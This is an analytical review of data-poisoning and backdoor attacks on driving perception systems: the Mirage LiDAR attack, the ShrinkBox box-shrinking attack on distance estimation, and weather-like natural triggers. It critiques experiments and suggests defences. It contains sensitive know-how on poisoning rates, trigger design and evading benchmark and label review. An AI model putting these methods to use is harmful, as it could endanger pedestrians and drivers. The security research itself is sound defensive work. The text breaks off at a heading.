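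Dunnett and colleagues also trained detectors on street images with traffic signs, then tested them on photographs of real signs that carried a physical trigger. BadDet+ hid 93–98% of signs when the trigger was added digitally in fixed positions, and 60–85% of the signs in the photographs. Only deleting boxes from the training data hid fewer than 1% of the photographed signs from Faster R-CNN and 70% from DINO. Physical triggers can therefore work, but success rates on digitally edited images don't reliably predict how well.

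### How can correct labels teach the wrong lesson?

In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes the recordings but leaves every label correct. The detector can still learn a false association, because it learns from whatever regularly appears with a label, including things unrelated to the object.

A detector also learns from the unlabeled parts of an image, because training treats any region without a box as background. In *Attacking by Aligning*, Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) scattered a small noise pattern over the empty parts of COCO photographs. All the labels remained correct, because the pattern covered no objects. The detector learned to associate the pattern with background, and when the researchers later put the pattern on an object, the detector failed to report that object. To produce false detections, they pasted the pattern onto real hair dryers, which are so rare in COCO that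 this changed only 0.16% of the images. The detector then reported hair dryers where there was only the pattern.

When Cheng and colleagues altered 10% of the training images, the pattern hid 93.5% of marked objects from YOLOv3, while mAP on clean images was 43.6 instead of 44.3. The attack still hid 92.6% of marked objects when they altered 5% of the images, but only 43.9% at 1%. It was less effective against Faster R-CNN and DETR, hiding 77.0% and 50.7% of objects respectively, even when every training image contained the pattern.

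To rule out simpler explanations, the researchers used only objects that the detector had found before they added the pattern, and that were at least five times as wide and as tall as the pattern. They also tested clean detectors, which lost at most 6.6% of the marked objects. The attack worked on BDD100K too, a collection of driving images, where it hid 97.5% of objects, again with digital triggers.

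Those tests used a pattern of fixed size. When Dunnett and colleagues scaled it to the size of the object, the attack hid only 33% of objects from FCOS and 38% from Faster R-CNN. Varying the pattern's size during training raised the figures to 55% and 62%. Changes in size matter on the road because a sticker on a car looks smaller the farther away the car is.

### Mirage and its 16 altered scans

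Mirage, which Parsons and Li presented in June 2026, applies a similar idea to LiDAR. The attacker puts a small object on correctly labelled cars. The object appears in the training scans as an unusual cluster of points, and the detector learns that the cluster is a sign of a car. At test time, the attacker puts the cluster on a pedestrian or a cyclist.

The attacker in this scenario can't see the developer's detector, so the cluster has to be one that detectors in general would report as a car. Parsons and Li trained a substitute detector, first on nuScenes and then on cars from KITTI. They placed a random cluster of points in the scans and moved the points step by step until the substitute reported a car there with high confidence. The finished cluster doesn't look like a car to a person. A cluster with the proportions of a car caused only 26% of targets to be detected as cars, compared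 with 61% for the rounder one in the same comparison.

They added the cluster to one car in each of 16 KITTI training frames out of 3,260, poisoning about 0.5% of the frames. They then continued training PointPillars, a common LiDAR detector already trained on KITTI, on the altered set. For the test, they put the cluster on 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists, one per frame.

Parsons and Li counted a target as misclassified if the detector no longer reported the pedestrian or cyclist but did report a car within 3 metres of the cluster. If it reported neither, they counted the target as vanished. For comparison, they repeated the poisoning, training and testing with a cluster whose points were left in random positions. They also tried both clusters on a second detector, SECOND.

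| Detector and cluster | Reported as a car | Vanished | Total disrupted | Change in clean mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, Mirage | 73.0% | 26.0% | 99.0% | −6.1 |
| PointPillars, random | 42.0% | 58.0% | 100.0% | −7.7 |
| SECOND, Mirage | 47.5% | 27.0% | 74.5% | −5.3 |
| SECOND, random | 56.5% | 27.5% | 84.0% | −6.0 |

On PointPillars, arranging the points raised the misclassification rate from 42% to 73%. With 200 targets, chance could shift either rate by about 7 points, far less than this gap. The arranged points turned 83% of cyclists into cars, compared with 63% of pedestrians. They didn't increase total disruption, because the random cluster already disrupted every target. Instead, they mostly caused people who would have vanished to be detected as cars. Planning software can still avoid a false car, so a vanished person may be the more dangerous result, and random points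 produced that result more often.

The 73% also depends on several choices. It includes cars the detector reported with a confidence as low as 0.1, while the Waymo baseline tracker, for example, discards anything under 0.2. Parsons and Li chose the setting from 360 combinations of poisoning rate, cluster size and density. At the density they used, the median success rate was 33%. They trained with only one random seed, so nobody knows how much the result would change if they ran the training again.

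On SECOND, the random cluster did better than Mirage at the main confidence threshold, even though Parsons and Li had made the attack much stronger by altering 10% of the frames, about 20 times as many as for PointPillars. They also counted false cars up to 5 metres away. When they raised the threshold to 0.5, Mirage succeeded 25.5% of the time and the random cluster 8.0%. The optimised points do seem to produce more confident false cars, but at that threshold they still fail about three times out of four.

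### Would anyone notice the poisoned detector?

Parsons and Li describe the poisoned detector's performance on normal data as close to a clean detector's, but its mAP was 57.5, which is 6.1 points, or nearly a tenth, below the original PointPillars score of 63.6. In *Attacking by Aligning*, scores on clean data fell by less than one point. A developer who compared the poisoned PointPillars with the original would surely ask what had gone wrong, even without suspecting an attack.

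They attribute the drop to the extra training, since the original detector had none and the detector trained with the random cluster lost even more. But both retrained detectors saw altered scans, so this comparison can't show whether the extra training or the altered scans caused the drop. To tell them apart, they needed a third detector with the same extra training on unaltered scans.

Even so, they are probably right about the cause. Clean mAP fell by roughly 5 to 9 points in all 360 combinations, including those in which they had altered only 0.1% of the frames, or three scans. It is hard to see how altering three scans could lower mAP by 5 points. The poisoning itself may well have almost no effect on the score, but the training method damaged the detector anyway, so the experiment hasn't produced a poisoned detector that a developer would want to release. Training the detector from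 the start on the altered data would be a better test.

A real object might also produce different points from the simulated ones. To make the cluster denser, Parsons and Li inserted four copies of each point, millimetres apart. At 10 metres, two laser beams separated by a tenth of a degree land about 17 millimetres apart, so a real sensor might not return such a dense cluster. Parsons and Li haven't built a reflective device, but they suggest that someone could wear one as a backpack or mount it on a bicycle, and they rate its visual stealth as moderate.

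They optimised the cluster on 600 KITTI frames, including the 16 they later poisoned. An attacker who leaves objects around for a company's test cars would lack this advantage, because they can't optimise the objects on the company's own recordings.

### Did the poisoning cause the failures?

The biggest gap in the Mirage experiment is that Parsons and Li report no control in which a cleanly trained detector is tested on pedestrians and cyclists with the added points. Their random cluster doesn't serve as that control, because the detector in that comparison had also trained on scans with random clusters.

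The poisoning may not have caused the detector to miss people. In the altered training scans, the cluster was always on a car with a correct box. This could teach a detector to see a car where there is a cluster, but nothing in those scans would teach it to miss an object. And if the detector had learned to miss pedestrians from the poisoned scans, more poisoning should have made the effect clearly stronger. But Parsons and Li found that total disruption was above 80% in most of their 360 combinations and varied much less than the share of false cars did, although the poisoning rate ranged from 0.1% to 15%.

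The added points might simply obscure the pedestrian. PointPillars divides a scan into narrow vertical columns and keeps a limited number of points in each. A distant pedestrian has few laser points of her own, so 1,000 extra ones could displace them or hide her shape in any detector, poisoned or clean. The detector may also have missed some of the pedestrians before the points were added. Parsons and Li, unlike Cheng and colleagues, don't describe checking for this.

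The false cars are better evidence of a backdoor, since the poisoned scans do connect the cluster with cars. But Parsons and Li had designed the cluster to look like a car to a clean substitute detector, so it might fool a clean PointPillars as well. It would then be an adversarial example, and an attacker could put the device on a bicycle without poisoning any data. Inspecting the training data would not protect against that. Parsons and Li could check this just by running the original PointPillars on the same 200 test frames, since they already had both.

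## How can a slightly smaller box hide a car's true distance?

Backdoor attacks on detectors usually make objects vanish, appear from nowhere or change class. *ODPure* (2026), which presents a method for removing backdoors, describes these three outcomes. But an attack can also make a detector draw a car's box slightly too small while still finding the car and labeling it correctly. Chaturvedi and colleagues did this with LiDAR scans. In camera images, a box that is too small matters because some warning systems estimate a car's distance from the height of its box.

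*ShrinkBox* (Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on such a system. When a car carries the trigger, the detector draws a slightly smaller box around it, and the system places the car about 5 metres too far away.

### From box height to distance

Cars look smaller the farther away they are. If a car of real height *H* is *h* pixels tall in the image, and the camera's focal length is *f* pixels, its distance is

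$$d = \frac{fH}{h}$$

*Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation Framework for Vehicle Safety Systems* (2026) gives the classical method for a single camera, which multiplies the focal length in pixels by the car's real height and divides by the height of its box in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a car 1.5 metres tall, a box 75 pixels high gives a distance of 20 metres, and a box 60 pixels high gives 25 metres. If the detector draws a 60-pixel box around the car that is 20 metres away, the formula therefore places it at 25 metres.

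The formula needs the car's real height, which varies between models. Height is still a better guide than width, as Shahzad, Hanif and Shafique (2024), in *DECADE*, point out, because a car's width in the image changes when it turns and its height barely does. For the attack, Shahzad and colleagues used a slightly more flexible formula:

$$d = \frac{k}{h} + c$$

They chose *k* and *c* to fit the cars in KITTI. For cars 10 to 60 metres away, the formula was wrong by 1.69 metres on average.

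The system under attack uses DECADE, a small neural network that estimates distances from a detector's output. Its designers intended it for smartphones, so that drivers could have collision warnings without paying for radar or LiDAR. Besides the height of the box, DECADE uses its width, diagonal, position and class, and the direction the object faces. The designers expected these additional inputs to reduce the effect of an error in any one of them. ShrinkBox largely defeats this protection because it reduces height, width and diagonal by the same percentage, so all three indicate the same wrong distance.

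### How much smaller is the box?

To alter a label, Shahzad and colleagues first estimated the car's distance from the height of its box. They added 5 metres, calculated how tall the box would be at that distance, and shrank the width in proportion.

If *c* is zero, height is inversely proportional to distance, so both sides of the box shrink by a factor of *d*/(*d* + 5). If the two boxes also share a centre, the smaller one lies entirely inside the larger. Their overlap is then the area of the smaller box, and the area they cover together is that of the larger. The IoU is therefore

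$$\text{IoU} = \left(\frac{d}{d+5}\right)^2$$

The table applies this to a car 1.5 metres tall, seen by a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The last column shows how many of the ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 the shrunken box would pass. These figures are calculated from the formula, not taken from the ShrinkBox paper.

| True distance | Correct box height | Shrunken box height | IoU | Thresholds passed |
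|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 150 pixels | 100 pixels | 0.44 | 0 of 10 |
| 20 m | 75 pixels | 60 pixels | 0.64 | 3 of 10 |
| 30 m | 50 pixels | 43 pixels | 0.73 | 5 of 10 |
| 40 m | 38 pixels | 33 pixels | 0.79 | 6 of 10 |
| 60 m | 25 pixels | 23 pixels | 0.85 | 8 of 10 |

The same 5 metres is half the distance to a car 10 metres away, but only an eighth of the distance to one 40 metres away. The farther the car, the less its box has to shrink. Solving the equation for distance shows where the error passes an IoU threshold *t*:

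$$d = \frac{5\sqrt{t}}{1-\sqrt{t}}$$

At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the shrunken box counts as correct for any car more than about 12 metres away. At 0.7, the car has to be more than about 26 metres away. KITTI uses 0.7 for cars, according to *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* (2012). A positive *c* would lower the IoU slightly. With *c* = 2, for example, the IoU at 20 metres falls from 0.64 to 0.61.

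In one example, Shahzad and colleagues shrank a car's box by 34% of its area, which gives an IoU of 0.66 if the smaller box lies inside the original. DECADE's estimate of that car's distance was wrong by almost 8 metres. The intended error was 5 metres, which can add to any error the system already makes.

### How much warning does the driver lose?

Shahzad and colleagues chose 5 metres because they considered it enough to delay a warning while changing the box only a little. It is also slightly more than the length of an average car, which they put at 4.5 metres. They measured errors in distance but didn't run a warning system. Dividing 5 metres by the speed at which the two cars approach each other gives an estimate of the delay.

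*Forward Collision Warning System Confirmation Test* (2013), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, sets out how late a warning may come. In one test, a car drives at 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, towards a stopped car. The system must warn the driver at least 2.1 seconds before the cars would collide, when they are 42 metres apart. Suppose a system is set to warn at exactly that point but overestimates the distance by 5 metres. It will warn the driver at 37 metres, with 1.85 seconds left. NHTSA ends the trial if there has been no warning by 1.9 seconds, so the system would fail.

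In another test, the car approaches a slower one at a closing speed of 40 km/h and must warn the driver 2.0 seconds ahead. The same error delays the warning by 0.45 seconds, leaving the driver 1.55 seconds. A fixed distance error causes a longer delay at lower closing speeds.

If the warning comes a quarter of a second late, a driver who waits for it before braking will start braking 5 metres closer to the stopped car. Suppose she slows by 7 metres per second every second, and a timely warning would have let her stop just short of the car. After the late warning, she will hit it at √(2 × 7 × 5), or about 8.4 metres per second (30 km/h). If a timely warning would have let her stop with 6 metres to spare, she will still stop in time. Shahzad and colleagues therefore overstate the danger when they write that a higher distance error is "guaranteed to cause traffic accidents".

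In the first test, the warning is due when the cars are 42 metres apart. At that distance, the shrunken box has an IoU of about 0.80 with the correct one, so it would count as a correct detection under KITTI's usual grading.

### Six detectors at nine poisoning rates

Shahzad and colleagues tested the attack on six detectors from the YOLO family, which developers often use when they need fast results. The six were the tiny, small and medium versions of YOLOv9 and the nano, small and medium versions of YOLOv10, so none was larger than medium. The researchers trained each one separately on clean KITTI data and at nine poisoning rates, producing six clean detectors and 54 poisoned ones.

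The researchers altered labels only for cars that were between 10 and 60 metres away, not cut off by the edge of the image, and not too hidden by other objects. The training set contained 14,800 such cars, and the poisoning rates are percentages of that number. A rate of 4% therefore means 592 altered labels, or about 1.7% of all 35,450 labels in the training set. For the test, they put the trigger on all 1,701 eligible cars in a separate set of images.

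At the 4% rate, the attack succeeded against the largest YOLOv9 in 96% of cases. Larger detectors were easier to attack, especially when few examples were poisoned. At 1%, the attack succeeded in 31% of cases against the smallest YOLOv10 and 87% against the largest. At 2%, success rates for the three YOLOv9 detectors ranged from 81.5% for the smallest to 91.9% for the largest. Shahzad and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning unusual associations along with the common ones. The same capacity probably helps them on clean images, where the largest YOLOv10 scored an mAP of 64.8 and the smallest 55.2, so choosing a detector for its accuracy may also make the system more vulnerable.

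The paper's main result is that average distance error on cars with the trigger rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres, but that was for a detector trained with half of the eligible labels (7,400) altered. When 10% or 20% were altered, the error was about 5 metres. Shahzad and colleagues also report that detectors with an attack success rate of at least 95% generally reached an error of 5 metres, so the detector poisoned at 4% was probably close to that. When the smallest YOLOv10 was poisoned at 1%, most attacks failed and the error was only 2.56 metres.

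Their definition of success leaves out some failures. They considered only predicted boxes that had an IoU of at least 0.6 with the shrunken label. Among these, an attack succeeded if the box's height was closer to the shrunken label's than to the correct one's. By the formula above, a correct, full-size box has an IoU below 0.6 with the shrunken label when the car is less than about 17 metres away. If the detector ignores the trigger on such a car and draws the correct box, their calculation omits the case, which should count as a failed attack.

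The reported success rates may therefore be too high for nearby cars. The overall distortion is probably modest, because the average distance error could hardly reach 5 metres if many boxes had stayed at full size. This holds only if Shahzad and colleagues didn't leave the same cars out of that average.

### Would a standard benchmark miss it?

Shahzad and colleagues say that standard benchmarks can't detect the attack, because mAP stays the same even on images with the trigger. But they also shrank the labels of the test cars, so a detector could score well by repeating the attacker's error. This can happen whenever the test labels share the faults of the training labels.

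Even with these labels, the score stayed level only when the poisoning rate was about 5% or more. At 1%, the three YOLOv9 detectors scored between 6.8 and 15.3 points lower on cars with the trigger than on cars in clean images. Shahzad and colleagues think these detectors had seen too few examples to learn the new size accurately. At 10% and 20%, the gap was at most 1.5 points. At very high rates, the detectors did better on cars with the trigger than on cars without it. The 96% success rate came at a poisoning rate of 4%, just below the range where, according to the paper, mAP hides the attack.

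If mAP is measured against correct labels, it should reveal the attack on these test images at any poisoning rate high enough for the attack to work. Shahzad and colleagues used the correct labels to measure the attack's success, but they report no mAP against them. They used the version of mAP that averages over ten IoU thresholds, which is quite sensitive to box size. A detector that reproduced the shrunken labels perfectly would get credit for a car 40 metres away at only six of the ten thresholds, and for a car 10 metres away at none. At a single threshold of 0.5, most of the shrunken boxes would still count as correct.

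An error in metres would be easier to interpret, and KITTI records the true distances needed to calculate it. The clean detectors combined with DECADE were wrong by 1.62 to 1.71 metres on average, so an error of 5 metres would stand out. Metrics that weigh an error by its effect on safety could also show it. But correct labels and better metrics don't help if the test images don't contain the trigger, because the poisoned detectors estimated distances about as well as the clean ones on images without it.

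### Small label changes and a large patch

Shahzad and colleagues argue that a quick look through a dataset would expose missing boxes or wrong classes, but not boxes slightly too small. That is plausible for distant cars. At 40 metres, the top and bottom edges in the example above each move by about 2 pixels, and an honest annotator could easily be that far off. At 10 metres, they each move by 25 pixels, and the box visibly cuts off parts of the car. To show that the attack is hard to notice, the paper offers an example image, but it reports no trial with human reviewers or checking software.

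The trigger, a picture of a Poké Ball from the Pokémon games pasted over the middle of the car, is much easier to see than the change to the label. Reviewers who check only whether each car has a box might let it through, but anyone who looked at a few dozen of the altered images would probably ask why the cars had Poké Balls on them. An attacker could try a less conspicuous trigger, but the experiments don't show whether the detector would learn it equally well.

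Shahzad and colleagues added the patch digitally to both the training and the test images, so their results also don't show whether a real object would work as the trigger. In traffic-sign tests by Dunnett and colleagues, attacks often became weaker with a physical trigger. A warning system would also have to recognise the patch from far enough away for the delay to matter.

### Other ways to measure distance

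Software can also estimate a car's distance by finding where the car touches the road in a camera image. It assumes that the road is flat and takes the bottom edge of the box as the point of contact. The lower that edge is in the image, the closer the car is.

Shrinking the box around its centre raises the bottom edge, so this method also overestimates the distance, but by less. With the camera 1.5 metres above the road, the altered box would make the car 20 metres away seem about 22 metres away, compared with 25 metres by box height. Software could check whether the two estimates disagree, but a 3-metre gap might look like the effect of a bump in the road. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation Framework for Vehicle Safety Systems* reports that tilting the vehicle by just 2 degrees can cause errors of more than 10% at typical following distances.

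Some systems estimate the time until a collision without calculating distance. *Time to Contact Relative to a Planar Surface* explains that one camera can recover the ratio of distance to speed without knowing the object's size. *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, by Dagan, Mano and colleagues, calculates the time from the size and position of vehicles in the image, and *Development of a Camera-Based Forward Collision Alert System* uses the change in image scale. In the simplest version, the software divides a car's height in the image by the rate at which that height is growing. If the car is at distance *d* and the gap closes at speed *v*, the result is *d*/*v*.

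This wouldn't necessarily protect against ShrinkBox. If the software takes the height from the poisoned detector's boxes, and the detector has learned the right shrinkage for each distance, the height is *k*/(*d* + 5). Dividing that height by its rate of growth gives (*d* + 5)/*v*, which is too long by 5/*v*, the delay calculated earlier. From frame to frame, the box grows as it would if the car were 5 metres farther away. The software would have to measure the growth from something other than the box, such as the gap between the car's tail lights.

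*Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2026) proposes estimating a car's distance from the height of the characters on its number plate, which varies little because regulations set it. It reports an error of less than 0.13 metres. Shrinking the car's box doesn't change the size of the characters, so a system could compare the distance estimated from the box with the distance estimated from the characters.

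According to the same paper, production cars get the distance to the vehicle ahead from radar, laser scanners or pairs of cameras. Such a car would have a second measurement that doesn't depend on the detector's box. ShrinkBox is a greater danger to cheap single-camera systems, the kind DECADE's designers hoped to bring to drivers who can't afford the other sensors.

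## Could a rare natural condition act as the trigger?

An attacker who uses a red umbrella or a reflective object as the trigger has to get it into the scene at the right moment, whereas fog, glare and nighttime rain occur on their own. If poisoning could tie a failure to one of these natural conditions, the attacker would have nothing more to do after tampering with the training data, and crash investigators would find no odd object to explain the failure. However, the attacker couldn't choose when the detector failed or in whose car. That might suit someone who wants to damage a manufacturer, but not someone targeting a particular person.

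### Weather in the driving experiments

A search found no experiments that poisoned a driving detector so that weather, brightness or colour triggered the failure, although one may exist. In the attacks on driving systems that it did find, the trigger has to work despite the weather.

*Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) uses mud spots or dirt on the lens as triggers and designs them to work in sunlight, shadow and rain. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) reports that traffic cones did up to 5% better than mud at night, probably because they are easier to see. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023), a T-shirt with the trigger still hid people from the detector in the rain. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) simulates fog by deleting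 5% of the LiDAR points and rain by making the road more slippery, and the attack still worked in both.

*BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a model that predicts driving video, using a delivery rider in yellow as the trigger. The researchers adapted the rider to dark and wet scenes, partly to keep the backdoor from depending on one kind of lighting. An attacker who wanted a backdoor that worked only at night might skip this step, but the rider would still have to appear in the scene.

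The term "natural trigger" can be misleading, because in *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) it means an everyday object that someone has to wear, such as a hat or T-shirt. VillainNet comes closer to a weather trigger, since rain could make the car switch to the poisoned network, but a detector with only one network has no other network to switch to.

### Subpopulation attacks

The main evidence that a natural condition could act as the trigger comes from models that classify images, text or tables of personal data. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack that makes a model fail on one group of ordinary inputs but keep working on the rest.

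A function *F* defines the group. It equals 1 if an input *x* belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't. If *f* is the model trained on clean data, *f*ₚ the model trained on poisoned data, and *y* the correct label, two quantities describe the attack:

$$\text{target damage} = P(f_p(x) \neq y \mid F(x)=1) - P(f(x) \neq y \mid F(x)=1)$$

$$\text{collateral damage} = P(f_p(x) \neq y \mid F(x)=0) - P(f(x) \neq y \mid F(x)=0)$$

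Target damage is the rise in the error rate inside the group that *F* selects, and collateral damage is the rise everywhere else. The attacker wants target damage to be large and collateral damage to be small enough that a developer would attribute it to chance, such as below one percentage point. For a driving detector, *F* could select pedestrians at night in rain, and an error would be a missed pedestrian.

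In the scenario that Jagielski and colleagues studied, the attacker can't see or alter the developer's data but can add examples to it. The attacker has a similar dataset and searches it for a vulnerable group, either by using annotations such as age and race or by clustering images that a trained neural network treats as similar. The attacker then copies examples from that group, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the developer's training set.

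The researchers tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They report that adding 126 images produced an error of 74% in one group, while accuracy elsewhere stayed similar. In their detailed results, the 74% is a rise in error and the average group size is 144. Both 126 and 144 are less than 0.6% of the 25,000 training images. For a model that sorted face photographs by gender, adding 29 images raised the error in one group by 50 percentage points.

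For the five worst-hit groups, the error outside the target group rose by an average of 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 points on the faces. A developer could easily overlook the increase on CIFAR-10 but might question the larger one on the faces.

Each headline result comes from the worst-hit of about 100 clusters. The average damage across the ten worst-hit CIFAR-10 clusters was 52 points. The clusters were also small. If the cluster of 29 faces was as common in the test set as in the training set, it had about 25 test faces, and the attack caused about a dozen more errors on them.

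The clusters suited the attack because the network already represented their members similarly, and it is not known whether a detector does the same for pedestrians in night rain. Annotated groups are a better comparison, and they were harder to attack. With a smaller face model, the most vulnerable cluster lost 56 points, while the most vulnerable annotated group lost 40. The attack also did less damage when the attacker knew less about the model. When the researchers clustered the CIFAR-10 images with a different network from the one under attack, the damage to the worst-hit groups fell to about 16 points.

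### Why some learners can't be defended

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that a certain kind of learner has no defence against these attacks. Their proof assumes that the data consists of *k* separate groups, that there are two possible labels, and that the learner is local. A local learner gives everything in a group the same label, based only on that group's training labels. To make the fewest errors, it picks the majority label.

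If the dataset has *n* examples, the smallest group has at most *n*/*k* of them. The attacker copies every example in that group and gives the copies the opposite label. Each label now appears equally often in the group, and by assumption no data outside the group shows which is correct. The learner can't distinguish the attacker's half from the original, because the dataset would look the same if the other half were false.

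If the smallest group makes up a share *α* of a dataset with *n* examples, fewer than 2*αn* added examples are enough, with probability at least 1 − exp(−*αn*/2). In the paper's example, a group that makes up 1% of 1,000 examples needs no more than 20, with probability above 99%.

Data-cleaning software can remove correctly labelled examples for the same reason. Jagielski and colleagues built a small artificial dataset with three groups of 20 points and added 30 wrongly labelled points to one group. They then applied TRIM, a method that repeatedly trains a model and discards the examples it fits worst. Because wrong labels were the majority in that group, TRIM discarded correctly labelled points and made the damage worse.

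The proof doesn't cover a deep object detector. A detector learns to recognise pedestrians in night rain partly from frames taken in other conditions, because features such as heads and legs appear in both. The thousands of correctly labelled people in those other frames can therefore help it resist the false labels. Earlier theoretical work by Vitaly Feldman suggests, based on some experimental evidence, that neural networks may behave like local learners, but this remains a conjecture. The theorem also concerns a choice between two labels, while a detector outputs boxes and confidence scores.

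The theory also applies only to defences without human input. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a developer could defend against the attack with a varied and carefully annotated validation set, provided it included the targeted group. Their experiments don't fully match the theory. Some groups were hard to attack, and no group's accuracy fell to zero, even with two wrong labels for every correct one.

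### 200 pedestrians at night in the rain

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 frames, and 200 of them each show one pedestrian at night in rain. An attacker at the labelling company can delete boxes but can't add recordings. To corrupt more than half of those 200 frames, the attacker has to delete 101 boxes, which affects about 0.1% of the dataset.

*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem to attacks like this one, which alter existing labels. Once more than half of a group's labels are wrong, a fully local learner gets the whole group wrong. By that standard, 101 deletions would be enough.

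However, a detector gives a confidence score, not just a yes or no. If it treated these 200 pedestrians alike and learned nothing from any others, its confidence should match the share of them that still have boxes, as in the umbrella example. The table shows this confidence for four different numbers of deleted boxes.

| Deleted boxes | Share of all frames | Share of the group | Expected confidence |
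|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010% | 5% | 0.950 |
| 101 | 0.101% | 50.5% | 0.495 |
| 133 | 0.133% | 66.5% | 0.335 |
| 161 | 0.161% | 80.5% | 0.195 |

If the attacker deleted 101 boxes, the detector would still report a pedestrian with a confidence of about 0.5. Waymo's baseline tracker discards only detections below 0.2, so it would keep this one. Getting below that threshold would require deleting 161 boxes. That is still a tiny share of the dataset, and missing 200 pedestrians would hardly change the overall score. But the deletions would stand out to anyone who looked at this group separately, because random errors at a rate of 5% would remove only about 10 of its boxes.

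The calculation assumes that the detector separates night rain completely from everything else. Gupta and colleagues tested how far real models separate one group from the rest, using 1,626 poisoning runs on online comments, celebrity photographs and personal data from the Adult dataset. They used annotated groups, which makes their results more relevant to weather than results for clusters are.

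Attacks on the smallest groups lowered accuracy by an average of only 9 points for photographs and 4 points for comments, and the researchers concluded that attacks on small annotated groups seem infeasible. The smallest group of photographs had 226 of the 162,770 training images, or 0.14%. The night-rain group has a similar share, 0.2%, so this result is the best available evidence that the attack in the example would fail.

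Another of their results points the other way. A group of 314 harmless comments annotated as "buddhist" made up only 0.12% of the comments. When two-thirds of the group's labels were wrong, accuracy on it fell by 2 points with the smallest language model but by 82 points with a larger one. Gupta and colleagues suspect that groups are easier to attack when the input shows membership plainly. A few words can show that a comment is about Buddhists, while an image model has to work out someone's age or hair colour from pixels. Night rain darkens the whole frame and covers the road with reflections, so a detector could probably recognise it more easily than age. Nobody seems to have measured whether that is enough for night rain to work as a trigger.

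### Which groups and models are more vulnerable?

Larger models were generally more vulnerable. In Gupta and colleagues' tests with two wrong labels for every correct one, the damage to the largest models was 89% greater than to the smallest on the Adult data, 45% greater on the comments and 22% greater on the photographs. Shahzad and colleagues attribute the same trend in YOLO detectors to larger models being better at learning unusual associations. That explanation probably applies here too. For the largest groups, though, model size made almost no difference.

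The difficulty of an attack also depends on the group it targets. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, counted how many poisoned examples it took to make a model misclassify at least half of a group. Nearly all groups were easy to attack when the two classes overlapped heavily, but when the classes were well separated, the difficulty varied by group, depending especially on where the group lay in relation to the others.

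The best predictor of how easily a group could be attacked was a difference in loss. Rose and colleagues took a model that misclassified the group but otherwise fitted the clean data as well as possible, and compared its loss on that data with the normal model's. Groups with a small difference were easy to attack. The experiments used only simple linear models, on artificial data and the Adult dataset. If the result carries over to detectors, it would be easier to make a detector miss a pedestrian faintly visible in the rain than one under a street lamp, because faint pedestrians are rare and the detector already has low confidence when detecting them.

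### Attacks that change only the labels

A labelling contractor could look for a feature that some images already have and use it as a trigger. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) illustrates the idea with cloudy days. If every training image taken under clouds has the same wrong class, the model may learn that clouds mean that class. ("Clean-image" means that the pictures stay as they were. The labels are wrong, so this is an altered-label attack.)

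Clouds were only an illustration. For the experiment on CIFAR-10, the researchers calculated a score from a square of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner of each image. They relabelled the 5% of images with the highest scores as frogs and trained a standard image classifier, ResNet20, on the result. They then tested two ways of activating the backdoor:

- New images that happened to have a high score came out as frogs 89.9% of the time.
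- Images that the researchers had edited slightly to raise the score came out as frogs 48.2% of the time.

With another type of network, the figures were 62.7% for untouched images and 39.1% for edited ones. Untouched images therefore activated this backdoor more reliably, as a natural trigger requires. When the researchers altered only 2% of the labels, most edited images no longer activated it, but untouched ones were still likely to.

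Nine pixels in a corner are a much simpler feature than fog, though. The researchers also designed the score to pick out exactly as many images as they wanted to relabel. An attacker who uses a real condition can't control how many images show it, and too many correctly labelled ones would defeat the backdoor, as with the red umbrellas. A narrower condition, such as night and rain together, would suit the attacker better.

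Requiring several objects to appear together can also narrow the trigger condition. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* describes an earlier attack on models that list everything in a picture, where the trigger was a combination of classes, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light. It argues that this isn't a traditional backdoor, because the attacker can't activate it at will. A self-driving car could still encounter such a trigger by chance, since many junctions contain all three objects.

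*CIS-BA* (2025) applies a similar idea to an object detector. The trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead, which the researchers found in 1,779 of COCO's 118,287 training images. They tested the attack on nine phone videos that were not driving recordings, at distances of 1 to 17 metres in some of them. Many pedestrians hold umbrellas overhead on rainy days, so if such a backdoor worked in a driving detector, rain would indirectly activate it without further action by the attacker.

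### A generator that searches for the trigger

*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative model to find suitable features automatically. The model learns to produce two versions of an image that differ in some feature, such as background colour, but belong to the same class. A second network learns to tell the versions apart. The attacker uses this network to score the real training images and changes the labels of those that most resemble the triggered version.

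The method needs few changed labels because it looks for a feature that a model can learn quickly. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues relabelled 0.5% of the images outside the target class. The backdoor then worked 97.9% of the time, and accuracy on normal images fell by less than one percentage point. They also tested the attack on regression, where a model predicts a number, and on segmentation, where it labels every pixel. These tests are somewhat more relevant to driving because detectors use regression to place their boxes, but neither used a detector.

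At test time, the attacker in these experiments passes each image through the generator, which adds the feature. The 97.9% therefore doesn't show what happens when the feature occurs by itself. Xu and colleagues derive a lower limit for the attack success rate (ASR) that helps to separate the two cases:

$$\text{ASR} \geq 1 - \delta - \epsilon$$

Here *δ* is how often the model fails to give the attacker's label to real images like the relabelled ones, and *ε* measures how much the edited images differ from those real ones. If a new scene already has the feature in the same form as the relabelled images, it needs no editing, so *ε* drops out and the success rate on such scenes is 1 − *δ*. This suggests that such scenes could activate the backdoor, but it gives no reason to expect the generator to find fog or glare as the feature.

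### Backdoors in models that nobody poisoned

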